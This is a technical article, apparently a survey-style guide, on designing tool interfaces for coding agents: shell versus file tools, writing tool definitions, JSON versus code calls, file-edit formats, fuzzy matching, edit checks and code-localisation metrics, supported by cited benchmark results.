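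In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested two commercial agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on programming tasks. Each agent ran with its normal tools, with bash and read-only browsing tools, or with a single tool that executes Python and shell code in a persistent session. The tests covered 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computation tasks, with three attempts at each. The success rate with the single code tool was within 3 percentage points of the rate with the cheapest alternative in every case.

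The costs differed more. On SWE-bench, Codex cost 19.9% less with the single code tool than with its normal tools. Claude Code cost 14.4% more, although that difference was not statistically significant. It produced 39.9% more output tokens, partly because it had to write each edit as a script. With bash and the browsing tools, Codex cost 4.8% more than with its normal set. Whether removing tools saves money depends on whether the model combines steps when it can.

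An average success rate can also hide a difference in reliability. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, had three models attempt 65 GitHub issues ten times with each of six interfaces. Success rates were broadly similar. But adding simple tools for searching, viewing, editing and creating files to bash made all three models more consistent. The measure was the chance that k attempts at the same issue all succeed. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate is

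C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An issue solved in nine attempts out of ten scores only 0.5 for k = 5.

With the extra tools, the average for k = 9 rose from 0.020 to 0.094 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest model, and from 0.252 to 0.283 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 65 issues, those gains equal about five more issues solved every time for Qwen and two more for Claude. Qwen's broken edits fell from 1.64 per attempt to 0.19, and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. The stronger models rarely made these mistakes with bash, and the extra tools increased their token use by splitting work into more turns.

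### Choosing by model, task and budget

A small pilot is the best way to find out which interface suits the model. The designer can run a few dozen of the intended tasks with a plain shell and again with basic file tools added, then compare the success rate, the cost, and how often the model calls tools that do not exist or ends an attempt without making an edit. A few dozen tasks are enough to reveal a problem as large as Mistral's, but not to settle a difference of 3 points. If the model regularly calls missing tools or gives up before editing, it should get the file tools. Otherwise, a plain shell is the better starting point for command-line work and small repairs.

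Some tasks are exceptions to this. If the task is to write a large program from scratch, the ProgramBench results are a reason to include file tools even for a strong model. Tasks that involve images need a separate tool because a shell returns only text. If the product being evaluated will have a fixed list of approved tools, the evaluation should use that list, since a score obtained with a shell would apply to a different product. Mak and colleagues suggest letting the model call the approved tools from a program in such cases. In their tests, this always used fewer tokens than direct calls, but it raised the score noticeably in only one of four comparisons.

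If the budget allows only one interface for a mixed group of models, a shell with a few file tools is the safer choice. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, keeping the tools lowered a model's score by at most 6.7 points, while removing them lowered it by up to 23.2. A group of models that all passed the pilot can use the shell alone, which will often be cheaper.

Cost per solved task is a poor way to make this choice because it can favor the setup that solves fewer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Mistral cost about $3.79 per solved task with only a shell, compared with $4.58 with a set of tools, but it solved 116 fewer tasks with only the shell.

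## Writing tool definitions

An agent needs a definition for each of its tools, even if its only tool is a shell. A definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and an argument schema, which lists the arguments, their types and which are required. Designers usually explain the return value and likely errors in the description. For its SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic gave the bash tool a single argument, the command, but wrote a detailed description that covered escaping, the lack of internet access and how to run programs in the background.

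### How definitions reach the model

The model has no access to a tool's code. The harness puts the tool definitions into the prompt as text and resends them every turn. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a program called a server offer tools to any compatible agent. MCP sets the format of a definition but, according to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), does not set how much of the definition text goes into the prompt.

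Definitions vary widely in size. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), 29 simple tools used just over 2,000 tokens, or about 70 each. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example of five MCP servers whose 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 each. In the 50-call run from the first section, the simple set would add about 100,000 input tokens. The larger set would add about 2,750,000, nearly tripling the run's total.

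### A search tool before and after

Suppose the agent in the leap-year project has this tool, which looks for an exact piece of text:

```json
{
  "name": "search",
  "description": "Search the project.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": {"type": "string"},
      "path": {"type": "string"},
      "options": {"type": "object"}
    },
    "required": ["query"]
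  }
}
```

All of the following calls fit the schema, and all of them go wrong:

- `{"query": "Where is the leap-year check?"}` looks for that sentence in the code and finds nothing.
- `{"query": "def is_leap.*year"}` is a search pattern, but the tool treats it as literal text and again finds nothing.
- `{"query": "IS_LEAP", "options": {"ignoreCase": true}}` contains a guess. The real option is `ignore_case`, and the tool silently skips options it does not recognise.
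- `{"query": "is_leap", "path": "tests"}` works at first but fails once the agent has moved to another directory.

The first three calls are the most harmful, because "no matches" looks like evidence that the code does not exist. A better definition prevents most of this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_file_contents",
  "description": "Find exact text in the project's files. Does not accept questions or regular expressions. Returns the path, line number and text of each matching line. To find files by name, use find_files.",
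  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "text": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Exact text to find, e.g. def is_leap"
      },
      "directory": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Absolute path, e.g. /project/tests. Default: /project"
      },
      "ignore_case": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "description": "Default: false"
      }
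    },
    "required": ["text"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The last line of the schema lets the harness reject an unknown argument instead of ignoring it.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a tool for stock prices. The tool's description offers a choice between a period and "start and end", but doesn't list the two dates as arguments or give their format. In the paper's scenario, users ask about a few weeks and the model requests several years of prices. Adding `start_date` and `end_date`, with the format yyyy-mm-dd, solves the problem.

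### What better descriptions change

Hasan and colleagues had three language models grade the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. By this measure, 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly and 89.3% lacked adequate guidance on when or how to use it. The team then had a model rewrite the descriptions for MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in areas such as finance and web search. Across four models, the success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. Results improved in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and task area and got worse in four.

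They also report a median increase of 67% in the number of steps, but this is less certain because, for three of the models, they compared their own runs with scores another team had published. They ran both versions themselves only for Qwen3-Next-80B, whose average fell from 9.46 steps to 6.97 while its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2%. That model also received shorter descriptions, which covered only purpose, usage guidance and limitations.

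Longer descriptions were not always better. GPT-4.1 solved 57.5% of finance tasks with the full descriptions and 67.5% with only the purpose and usage guidance. The shorter version kept a useful tip about setting the end date one day late and dropped the model-written limitations, which contained a confusing remark about a contradiction. On location tasks, the same cut lowered the score from 31% to 20%. Each difference is only four or five tasks, so the results mainly show that a designer should test a description on the intended tasks.

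Removing the examples made no significant difference in this study, but in Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. Sample calls probably help most where a schema doesn't specify a convention, such as whether a user's ID is `12345` or `USR-12345`, but a simple search tool hardly needs them.

Designers can have a language model write the first revision. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) found that one such rewrite achieved most of the available improvement in a production system that used the descriptions to choose which skill handled a request. A person should still check the result for mistakes like the confusing remark above.

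The argument schema also affects which tool a model picks. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five models equivalent tools that differed in only one part of the definition. When one of two email tools called the recipient `recipient_id` instead of `to`, models chose it only 1–10% of the time. With `receiver`, they chose it 35–51% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` implies an internal identifier, while the requests contained email addresses. Models also tended to prefer tools with separate arguments to tools with a single object containing them all, and often picked the first tool in the list if only the names differed.

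Any of these tools would have worked, so the experiment measured preferences rather than success rates. It still supports naming an argument after the value it takes. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends `user_id` over `user`, which makes sense if the tool expects an ID.

A schema can be clear but wrong. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) describes schemas in the benchmark StableToolBench that misstated what the servers required. Models could pick the right tool, follow its schema and still get an error. Correcting the schemas made the results more meaningful, but no longer comparable with earlier scores. Before running an evaluation, the designer should call every tool with only its required arguments and check that each call works.

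### How much one tool should do

Anthropic recommends merging operations that agents often perform in sequence. For example, a `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it could replace separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event. This saves turns and keeps the lists out of the history. In an evaluation, however, merging can remove part of the task. With `schedule_event`, the score no longer reflects whether the agent can find a free time by itself.

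If an agent nearly always needs two pieces of information together, one tool call should return both. *VISUALSKILL* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for this, from agents that consulted illustrated guides while using a computer. One version of the tool returned a guide's text and all its pictures in a single call. With the other, the agent read the text and then had to request each picture separately, which it usually didn't do. Agents with the first version loaded about ten times as many pictures.

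Guidance on whether related operations should be separate tools or options of one tool comes mostly from practitioners. Anthropic's SWE-bench agent had one tool for viewing, creating and editing files, while Fan and colleagues used separate ones. Wang and colleagues list the right size of a tool as an open problem, because large tools are inflexible and small ones require more planning. One practical rule is to split a tool when its options need different arguments. For example, if creating a file requires its text and viewing a file requires a line range, a simple combined schema has to make both arguments optional, so it allows a request to create a file without any text.

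### Paths, defaults and error messages

Anthropic's SWE-bench agent made mistakes with relative file paths after it left the project's main directory. The developers changed the tool to require absolute paths, and *Building effective agents* reports that the model then used them flawlessly. Anthropic gives no error rates, but the change is easy to make and the reason for it is clear. Relative paths are less risky in a harness like mini-SWE-agent, where a `cd` in one turn has no effect on the next.

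The advice on defaults also comes from practice. A default saves the agent from choosing a value that doesn't matter to its task, and the tool description should state the default. The default should not silently exclude likely answers. If the search tool covered only Python files by default, an agent looking for a setting in a configuration file would wrongly conclude that it wasn't there.

Reading the agent's tool calls can reveal problems with a tool's definition. After launching a web search tool, Anthropic noticed that Claude kept adding "2025" to its queries, which made the results worse. Anthropic fixed this by changing the tool's description.

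When a call fails, the error message should name the faulty argument and give a valid alternative:

```
Error: directory must be an absolute path, but the call gave "tests".
To search that directory, use "/project/tests".
```

Many real tools return much less. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and called their tools automatically. Of the 5,983 results that servers marked as normal, GPT-4.1 judged 3,536 to be errors. Some may have occurred because the testers lacked login details. One search tool returned only "error: job", and another tool returned "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs".

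The survey did not measure how much agents would benefit from better error messages. The closest evidence is from SWE-agent, where agents repeated a failed edit more often if the error message left out the code they had tried to insert. In an evaluation, the message should help the agent correct the call without giving hints about the task. The harness should also log tool failures separately so that a broken server isn't mistaken for a weak model.

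### Loading all tools at once or on demand

OpenAI's developer guide, which Microsoft quotes, suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at a time. Experiments show that the number of tools alone doesn't reliably predict performance. In *ToolDreamer* (2025), GPT-4.1 did about equally well with anywhere from 10 to 128 tools, but the additional tools were random and mostly easy to rule out. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy. The larger library contained near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions.

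The length of tool definitions also matters. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes 120 cloud-networking tools whose definitions took up between 56,000 and 166,000 tokens, depending on the model. As definitions filled more of the context window, the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

Stronger models may even benefit from a longer list of tools. *InData* (2025) compared a full set of 100 data-analysis tools with only the tools in each question's reference solution. Large models did better with the full set, which allowed other ways of solving the problem, while small models did better with the short list. Taking the list from the reference solution also gives away part of the answer, which makes it questionable for an evaluation.

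Some harnesses load tool definitions on demand. In Anthropic's version, the prompt starts with a search tool of about 500 tokens. The model searches for a term such as "github", and the platform adds the full definitions of the matching tools, typically three to five. This reduces the context used before work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700 in Anthropic's example. Accuracy in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

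The search adds a step and can miss the right tool. *ETOM* (2025) found that retrieving more tools helped with complex tasks but could hurt on simpler ones. An agent that finds a tool may still not use it. In *CodeCompass* (2026), agents had a tool that maps a project's dependencies and were explicitly told to call it before editing, but they never called it in 51 of 88 attempts.

Most coding and command-line benchmarks need only a handful of tools, and the harness can load them all in a fixed order. When definitions exceed 10,000 tokens, Anthropic suggests considering on-demand loading, while keeping the three to five most used tools always loaded. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a similar approach in OpenDev, a coding agent that loads its own tools at the start and finds external ones when needed. An earlier version of OpenDev assembled its prompt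 at the first request and left out any tools that connected later. To catch such errors, an evaluation should save the tool definitions that each prompt actually contained.

### Calls written as JSON and calls written as code

So far, every call has been a JSON object that names one tool and its arguments. With this format, a harness can easily check argument types, ask for permission and record each action. A model can instead write a short program in which the tools are functions. The program can call them in a loop, combine their results and print only what the model needs.

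Anthropic gives the example of asking an agent which employees exceeded their travel budget. With direct calls, the agent requests the expenses of 20 people one by one, and more than 2,000 expense items enter its history. With code, a loop fetches and adds up the expenses, and the model receives only the two or three names. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, code reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297.

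JSON is awkward when an argument itself contains code. Suppose the agent wants to write this line to a file:

```python
print("Leap years:\n", years)
```

As a JSON argument, it becomes:

```json
{"text": "print(\"Leap years:\\n\", years)"}
```

Each double quotation mark inside a JSON string needs a backslash before it, and the backslash in `\n` needs another. If the model omits the extra backslash in `\n`, the JSON is still valid and passes the harness's format check, but the file ends up with a real line break in the middle of a Python string, which is a syntax error. Sending the line through a shell command adds another set of quoting rules. Inside double quotes, for instance, a shell replaces the `$5` in a price with the value of a variable, which is usually empty.

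Anthropic advises against formats that make a model escape code. Writing actions as code avoids JSON escaping only if the harness accepts the program as plain text. In Anthropic's system for calling tools from code, the program is a string inside a JSON call, so the same escaping rules apply.

The best-known early comparison of code and JSON tool calls is CodeAct (2024). According to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), CodeAct found that code did better on tasks with several tools, mainly when calls could run in parallel or build on each other. Later results mostly agree. In *GeoJSON Agents* (2025), an agent that wrote code scored 97.1% on map-data tasks, while an otherwise similar agent that called functions scored 85.7%. The code-writing agent averaged slightly more attempts per task (1.35 against 1.27) because its programs did not always run the first time.

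*Simulate to Generalize* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. It generated training examples in both formats and discarded the failures. Running out of steps accounted for 25.76% of the discarded JSON attempts but only 0.02% of the discarded Python attempts. Each JSON step allowed only one call, so an agent needed a separate step for every call in a loop. A harness that accepts several JSON calls per step would reduce this disadvantage, although the agent would still have to combine the results itself.

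In the experiments by Mak and colleagues and Yang and colleagues in the previous section, code often lowered costs for newer commercial models but seldom raised their scores. Weaker models may have trouble with the format itself. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), letting models choose tools in ordinary text instead of a structured call raised accuracy from 69.1% to 87.5%. *HyperTool* (2026) found that the small model Qwen3-8B did better with one code-like tool for everything than with a mixture of that tool and single-step calls.

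Code is therefore worth offering when a task involves many dependent calls or large intermediate results. For a few simple actions, JSON calls are easier to check and log. If the agent writes code, the harness should record every tool call the program makes, since one turn may contain dozens.

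## Commands for editing files

In an edit command, the model specifies where to change the file and what the new text is. The main formats differ mostly in how the model identifies the place. It can give a line number, quote the old text, or avoid the problem by rewriting the whole file. The worst errors occur when the tool changes the wrong lines and reports success.

### One change in six formats

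Suppose `dates.py`, the file from the leap-year example, has 200 lines. Line 15, the faulty one, is `return year % 4 == 0`. Line 42, in another function called `is_olympic`, is identical.

To change one line of a 200-line file with a whole-file rewrite, the model has to write all 200 lines again. Sometimes it replaces some of the code with a placeholder such as `# rest of file unchanged`, and the tool saves the placeholder in place of that code.

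A line-range replacement gives only the position and the new text:

```
edit 15:15
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
end_of_edit
```

If the number is wrong, nothing in the command reveals it.

A unified diff is the format that `git diff` prints:

```
--- a/dates.py
+++ b/dates.py
@@ -14,3 +14,3 @@
 def is_leap(year):
-    return year % 4 == 0
+    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
 
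```

The text between the `@@` marks means that the passage starts at line 14 and is three lines long both before and after the change. A minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign marks an added one, and a space marks unchanged context (the last line here is blank). The model has to write the line counts before the lines themselves.

Exact search-and-replace has no numbers. The model quotes the old text and gives the new text:

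```
dates.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
=======
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Many tools take the text to replace and its replacement as arguments called `old_string` and `new_string`. The edit fails if the model misquotes a single space in `old_string`. The old text has to include the first line of the function because the `return` line occurs twice in the file, so it doesn't identify which occurrence to change.

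OpenAI's `apply_patch` looks like a unified diff without line numbers, and can use the first line of a function to narrow the search:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: dates.py
@@ def is_leap(year):
-    return year % 4 == 0
+    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
*** End Patch
```

The newest format adds a short hash to every line that the agent reads. A hash is a code computed from the line's content, so it nearly always changes when the line does. The agent reads

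```
14:a3|def is_leap(year):
15:f1|    return year % 4 == 0
```

and then refers to the line by its number and hash:

```
replace 15:f1
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The table gives rough token counts for the edit text alone. Exact counts depend on the tokenizer.

| Format | Tokens | Typical failure |
|---|---:|---|
| Whole-file rewrite | 2,000 | Omitted code |
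| Line range | 35 | Wrong or outdated line numbers |
| Unified diff | 70 | Wrong numbers, or context that doesn't match |
| Search-and-replace | 60 | Misquoted text, or several matching places |
| `apply_patch` | 60 | Malformed patches from models that don't know the format |
| Hash-addressed lines | 35 | Miscopied or outdated hashes |

Hashes also make every file view longer, by a few tokens a line.

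The number of tokens an edit command saves over a full rewrite depends on the length of the file. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) had a program write 97 known corrections in several formats and counted the tokens. For edits to prose documents, a full rewrite averaged 695 tokens, a unified diff 67 and search-and-replace 45. For fixes to short Python functions, a full rewrite averaged 54 tokens, a unified diff 55 and search-and-replace 38.

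### Why line numbers go wrong

In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write edits in different formats, then tested the edited programs on four Python benchmarks.

| Format | Average success rate |
|---|---:|
| Whole code | 57.1% |
| Unified diff without context lines | 14.1% |
| Unified diff with three context lines | 33.2% |
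| The same, with line numbers added to the source code | 37.7% |
| Context lines without line numbers | 54.4% |
| Whole functions | 57.3% |

Numbering the lines of the source code raised the score by only 4.5 points, so counting lines was not the model's only difficulty. Locating each edit by its context instead of its line number raised the score for a standard unified diff by 21 points. The experiment put numbered diffs at a disadvantage because its patch program relied on the line numbers and ignored the context lines. A standard patch program would have rejected many of the faulty edits, but this one applied nearly all of them, and a linter then found extensive damage.

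Replacing whole functions worked as well as rewriting all the code. On 80 longer tasks, models solved 40.8% by replacing functions and 39.8% by rewriting everything, and replacing functions took 16% fewer output tokens. Cheng and colleagues think a complete function is more natural for models to write than a few disconnected lines. Their models were small and got a second attempt on only one of the four benchmarks, so the gaps would probably be smaller for a current agent.

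Even a correct line number can go out of date. If the agent adds an import at the top of `dates.py`, the faulty line moves to 16, and `edit 15:15` overwrites the first line of the function. Althoubi (2026) measured this problem in *Look Before You Leap* with 640 edits to real Python files, specifying the correct result of each edit in advance. After a shift of one line, line-range edits silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. The shifts were artificial, so the figure measures how often an outdated number causes corruption, not how often agents use one. Selecting code by function name instead of line number was safer, but it still changed the wrong function in 12.7% of cases because some files had several functions with the same name.

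Line numbers can work if there is another way to check them. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that Microsoft trained on its own line-numbered patches. Each patch must also quote at least one existing line, even if it only inserts text. In preliminary experiments, this requirement reduced off-by-one errors.

### Quoting the old text

*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of formats across models. It uses 1,000 edits from real projects in five programming languages. In one task, the model receives the old and new versions of a file and has to write the difference in a given format. The table shows how often applying the model's answer to the old file produced the new one exactly.

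| Model | Unified diff | Search-and-replace |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 7% |

Search-and-replace was better for every model here except the smallest GPT. Glukhov and colleagues suggest this is because each replacement is independent, so one mistake doesn't spoil the others, and because the model doesn't have to keep line counts consistent. A variant of the unified diff that used the words ADD, DEL and CON instead of one-character markers did very badly, with GPT-4.1 scoring 8%. Such a format may look clearer to a designer but be unfamiliar to the model.

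The Diff-XYZ task tests only how well a model writes an edit, because the model already has the finished code. It therefore cannot detect an effect found in earlier tests with the coding assistant Aider, which Glukhov and colleagues cite. In those tests, switching from search-and-replace to unified diffs improved GPT-4 Turbo's results because the model left out less code.

Several matching places are the other weakness of quoted text. In Liu's test, search-and-replace failed on 11 of the 97 corrections, every time because the quoted text occurred more than once and the tool changed the first match. A program had chosen the quotations, and a model might have included more context. But the tool should not guess in any case. If an agent wants to change `is_olympic` and quotes only the `return` line, a first-match tool changes `is_leap` and reports success. A safe tool leaves the file alone and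 returns something like this:

```
Error: old text found at lines 15 and 42. The file is unchanged.
Include more of the surrounding code so that the text matches only once.
```

Most coding agents now edit files by some form of text matching. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of their source code, attributes this to developers independently discovering that it is more reliable. But developers also copy each other, so the method's popularity is weaker evidence of its reliability. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a similar study of eleven systems, found comments in OpenCode's matching code that credit two other agents, and a comment in the agent Hermes that credits OpenCode. The measurements above are a better reason to make exact search-and-replace the default.

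### The dispute over hash-addressed lines

When an edit command identifies lines by hashes of their content, the model does not have to reproduce old code, and an outdated reference usually fails instead of changing the wrong line. But identical lines always have the same hash, and if a hash has two hexadecimal characters, about one changed line in 256 keeps its old hash by chance.

In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (February 2026), the developer Can Bölük compared this format, which he calls hashline, with search-and-replace and an `apply_patch`-style format. He took files from the React project, introduced small bugs such as a flipped condition or a missing early return, and described each bug in plain English. The agent had tools to read, edit and write files, and succeeded if it restored the original code. He tested 16 models on 180 tasks, with three runs per task.

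The patch format was the worst for nearly every model. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of tasks with it and 68.3% with hashes. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens with hashes because it no longer kept retrying failed edits. According to *pi linehash edit*, the documentation of a similar tool, hashes beat patches for 14 of the 16 models. Hashes had a smaller advantage over search-and-replace. Bölük, who designed the hash format he was testing, writes that it matched or beat search-and-replace for most models, and reports a gain of 5 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

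In *Hashline vs Replace*, another developer, nwyin, tried to confirm the result before adopting hashes in a different harness. The test used similar artificial bugs in three languages, with 20 tasks per language and one attempt at each task. The table shows success rates with search-and-replace, then with hashes.

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% → 70% | 80% → 85% | 95% → 90% |
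| Qwen3.5-397B | 90% → 85% | 85% → 85% | 85% → 90% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65% → 50% | 75% → 70% | 45% → 55% |

A difference of five percentage points is only one task, so most of these differences mean little. The clearest pattern is in Python, where the three models together solved 50 of 60 tasks with search-and-replace and 41 with hashes, though even that could be chance. nwyin suggests that Python's significant indentation makes line-based edits riskier, since the model has to supply the indentation without quoting the old line.

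nwyin also argues that Bölük's benchmark used a language server, a program that reports type errors and similar problems while someone edits code. An agent that receives such reports can repair a bad edit, and nwyin's agents did not receive them. If Bölük gave all three formats the same reports, they cannot explain the difference between formats by themselves. They could still change its size, because some formats produce mistakes that a type checker catches and others produce mistakes that it misses.

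The two tests' results are compatible. Bölük's largest gains from hashes were over a patch format that many of the models handled badly, and nwyin never tested that format. Both compared hashes with search-and-replace. Bölük found modest gains from hashes on JavaScript, and nwyin found no consistent winner. These results are good evidence against giving every model the same patch format, but they give little reason to replace a working search-and-replace tool. Hashes are more attractive where the interface would otherwise rely on line numbers alone.

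nwyin concludes that the choice of model matters much more than the edit format. For someone building a product, that may be true. In an evaluation, a format that costs one model 5 points and another nothing can reverse their order.

### Models trained on one vendor's format

OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to write edits in the format that `apply_patch` uses. When Glukhov and colleagues asked it for a unified diff without describing the format, it used OpenAI's format more than half the time, and only 34% of its answers produced the correct file. When the prompt described the unified diff format, 76% did. A short description is worth including even for a format this common.

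The reverse problem is larger. In Bölük's test, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed. Such a model may score badly even when its fix for the bug is correct. *Harness Engineering* describes how OpenCode avoids this by giving GPT models `apply_patch` and other models search-and-replace. Aider chooses among 13 formats according to the model. One version of Codex's patch tool uses a formal grammar to restrict the model's output to well-formed patches, but the grammar cannot ensure that the quoted lines are in the file.

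An evaluation of several vendors' models can use one edit format for all of them or let each model use its own. A shared format keeps the interface constant but may favour the vendor that trained on it. Letting each model use its own format comes closer to showing what it can do, but the systems then differ in interface as well as model. Search-and-replace is a reasonable shared format because no strong model in these tests did badly with it. In either case, the harness should log what share of each model's edits failed and why. If 50% of a model's edits fail, evaluators should give it a different edit tool before comparing its score with another model's.

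### Tolerant matching

Some tools accept quoted text that only nearly matches the file. They might ignore differences in indentation, or pick the passage with the highest similarity score, which is called fuzzy matching. This allows some edits that would otherwise fail, but risks changing the wrong part of the file.

Althoubi compared three ways of finding where an edit belongs, after changing indentation and shifting lines. Exact matching applied 17.6% of the edits correctly and rejected the rest. Ignoring whitespace raised this to 57.1%, still with no wrong changes. Fuzzy matching applied 97.7% correctly but silently changed the wrong place in the other 2.3%. When an edit had several separate parts, each with less text to match, the share of silent errors rose to 39%.

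Those disturbances were designed to break exact matching. In nwyin's runs with real models, 114 edits succeeded and 20 failed, and none of the successes depended on the tolerant matcher, which ignored whitespace and normalised special characters. About 11 of the failures quoted code that did not exist, about eight included line numbers copied from the file view, and only one was a whitespace problem. The designer can fix the line-number problem by telling the model in the tool description to leave the numbers out, or by having the tool recognise and remove them.

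A sensible order for an editing tool is to try an exact match first, then one that ignores whitespace, and to accept either only if it is unique. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent with this rule. If both fail, the tool gives the model the most similar line as a hint and leaves the file unchanged. In Python, a tool that ignores indentation when it searches also has to adjust the indentation of the new text.

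A designer who wants fuzzy edits can require one match to be clearly better than the rest. In Althoubi's version, the best match must have a similarity of at least 0.90 and lead the second-best by at least 0.20. This version made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of the disturbed single edits, compared with 98% for ordinary fuzzy matching, so the agent would have to retry much more often.

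Other products use a second model to help apply edits. Gemini CLI uses one to repair edits that don't match the file, and Bölük notes that Cursor trained a 70-billion-parameter model to merge draft edits into files. In an evaluation, the score then depends partly on the second model, so the evaluator should turn such repairs off or report them.

### Checks before and after an edit

Many harnesses tell the agent to read a file before editing it. Fan and colleagues' harness enforces this by requiring a complete read, and Bui's OpenDev checks for outdated reads. According to OpenCode's tool description, an edit without a prior read will fail, but *Harness Engineering* found no code that checks for a prior read. Comparisons of harnesses should therefore test whether such a rule is enforced by attempting an edit that breaks it.

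Requiring an agent to read a whole file before editing it is most useful for commands that rewrite the whole file or select lines only by number, because these give no evidence that the model knows what it is replacing. A command that requires the agent to quote the old text exactly already provides that evidence. A complete read can also use many tokens, such as 50,000 for a 5,000-line file at ten tokens a line. For long files, it is enough to require that the agent has read the lines it wants to replace.

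An error message for a failed edit should distinguish missing text from text that matches several places, because the remedies differ. If the text is missing, the model should re-read the file, and if it matches several places, the model should quote a longer passage. In *AT-AT* (2026), a system that automatically rewrites tool descriptions changed OpenCode's warning about missing text. The old version quoted the error message, while the new one tells the model to re-read the file and copy the text exactly, including whitespace and line endings. Hermes suggests rewriting the whole file after three failures, which is practical for a short file.

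An edit in the right place can still break the code. SWE-agent rejected edits with syntax errors, and removing that check lowered its score by 3 points in 2024. OpenCode instead saves the edit and adds the language server's messages to the result. Rejection keeps broken code out of the file but can block a change that needs two steps. A good compromise is to reject an edit if it turns a valid file into one that no longer parses, but to save edits that cause undefined names or type errors and report those errors. The tool should list new problems separately from existing ones, or the agent may start repairing unrelated code.

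After a successful edit, the command should return the changed lines, as in SWE-agent, so that the model can detect a misplaced change that the automatic checks missed.

Tests catch more errors than syntax checks do. If a test runner is available, the agent in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* can't submit its work until it has run the tests on its latest edits. Its test command runs the task's target tests and reports how many passed. In a benchmark that keeps those tests hidden, such a command would give the agent feedback on its own grade. An evaluation can safely require a test run before submission only if the agent uses the project's existing tests or tests it has written.

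## Finding the relevant code in a repository

Before an agent can edit code, it has to find the files and lines that the task requires changing. This step is called localisation. If the agent chooses the wrong file, good editing commands will not fix the bug.

*CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) traces such a failure in Django, a large Python web framework. Adding a certain kind of database field caused a crash because the field's constructor always marked it as unique. The bug report's example used another package, and the agent searched for `oauth2`, a word from that example that does not appear in Django. It worked through 13 files, none of which needed the fix, and ended after 74 actions and 3.2 million tokens without a patch. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in its agents' failures, in which the agent commits to a wrong file early and keeps editing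 it.

### Measuring localisation

Researchers usually treat the places that a reference fix changed as the correct answer. They then check how many of these are among the first k places that an agent or search tool returns:

recall@k = correct places among the first k / all correct places

Suppose a fix changes line 15 of `dates.py`, in the function `is_leap`, and lines 60 and 61 of `months.py`, in `days_in_month`. An agent returns this ranked list:

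1. `tests/test_dates.py`, `test_is_leap`, lines 1–9
2. `dates.py`, `is_leap`, lines 14–15
3. `cli.py`, `main`, lines 5–30
4. `months.py`, `month_name`, lines 20–28
5. `config.py`, `load`, lines 3–12

| Measure | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| File recall | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Function recall | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Line recall | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| At least one correct file | no | yes | yes |
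| Every correct file | no | no | yes |
| Every correct function | no | no | no |

An agent may find both files that need changes but only one of the two functions. Scores from different papers are often not comparable, because some papers count a task as a success if the agent lists one correct file, while others require all of them. A reference fix is also only one possible solution, so a correct repair elsewhere in the code counts as a miss.

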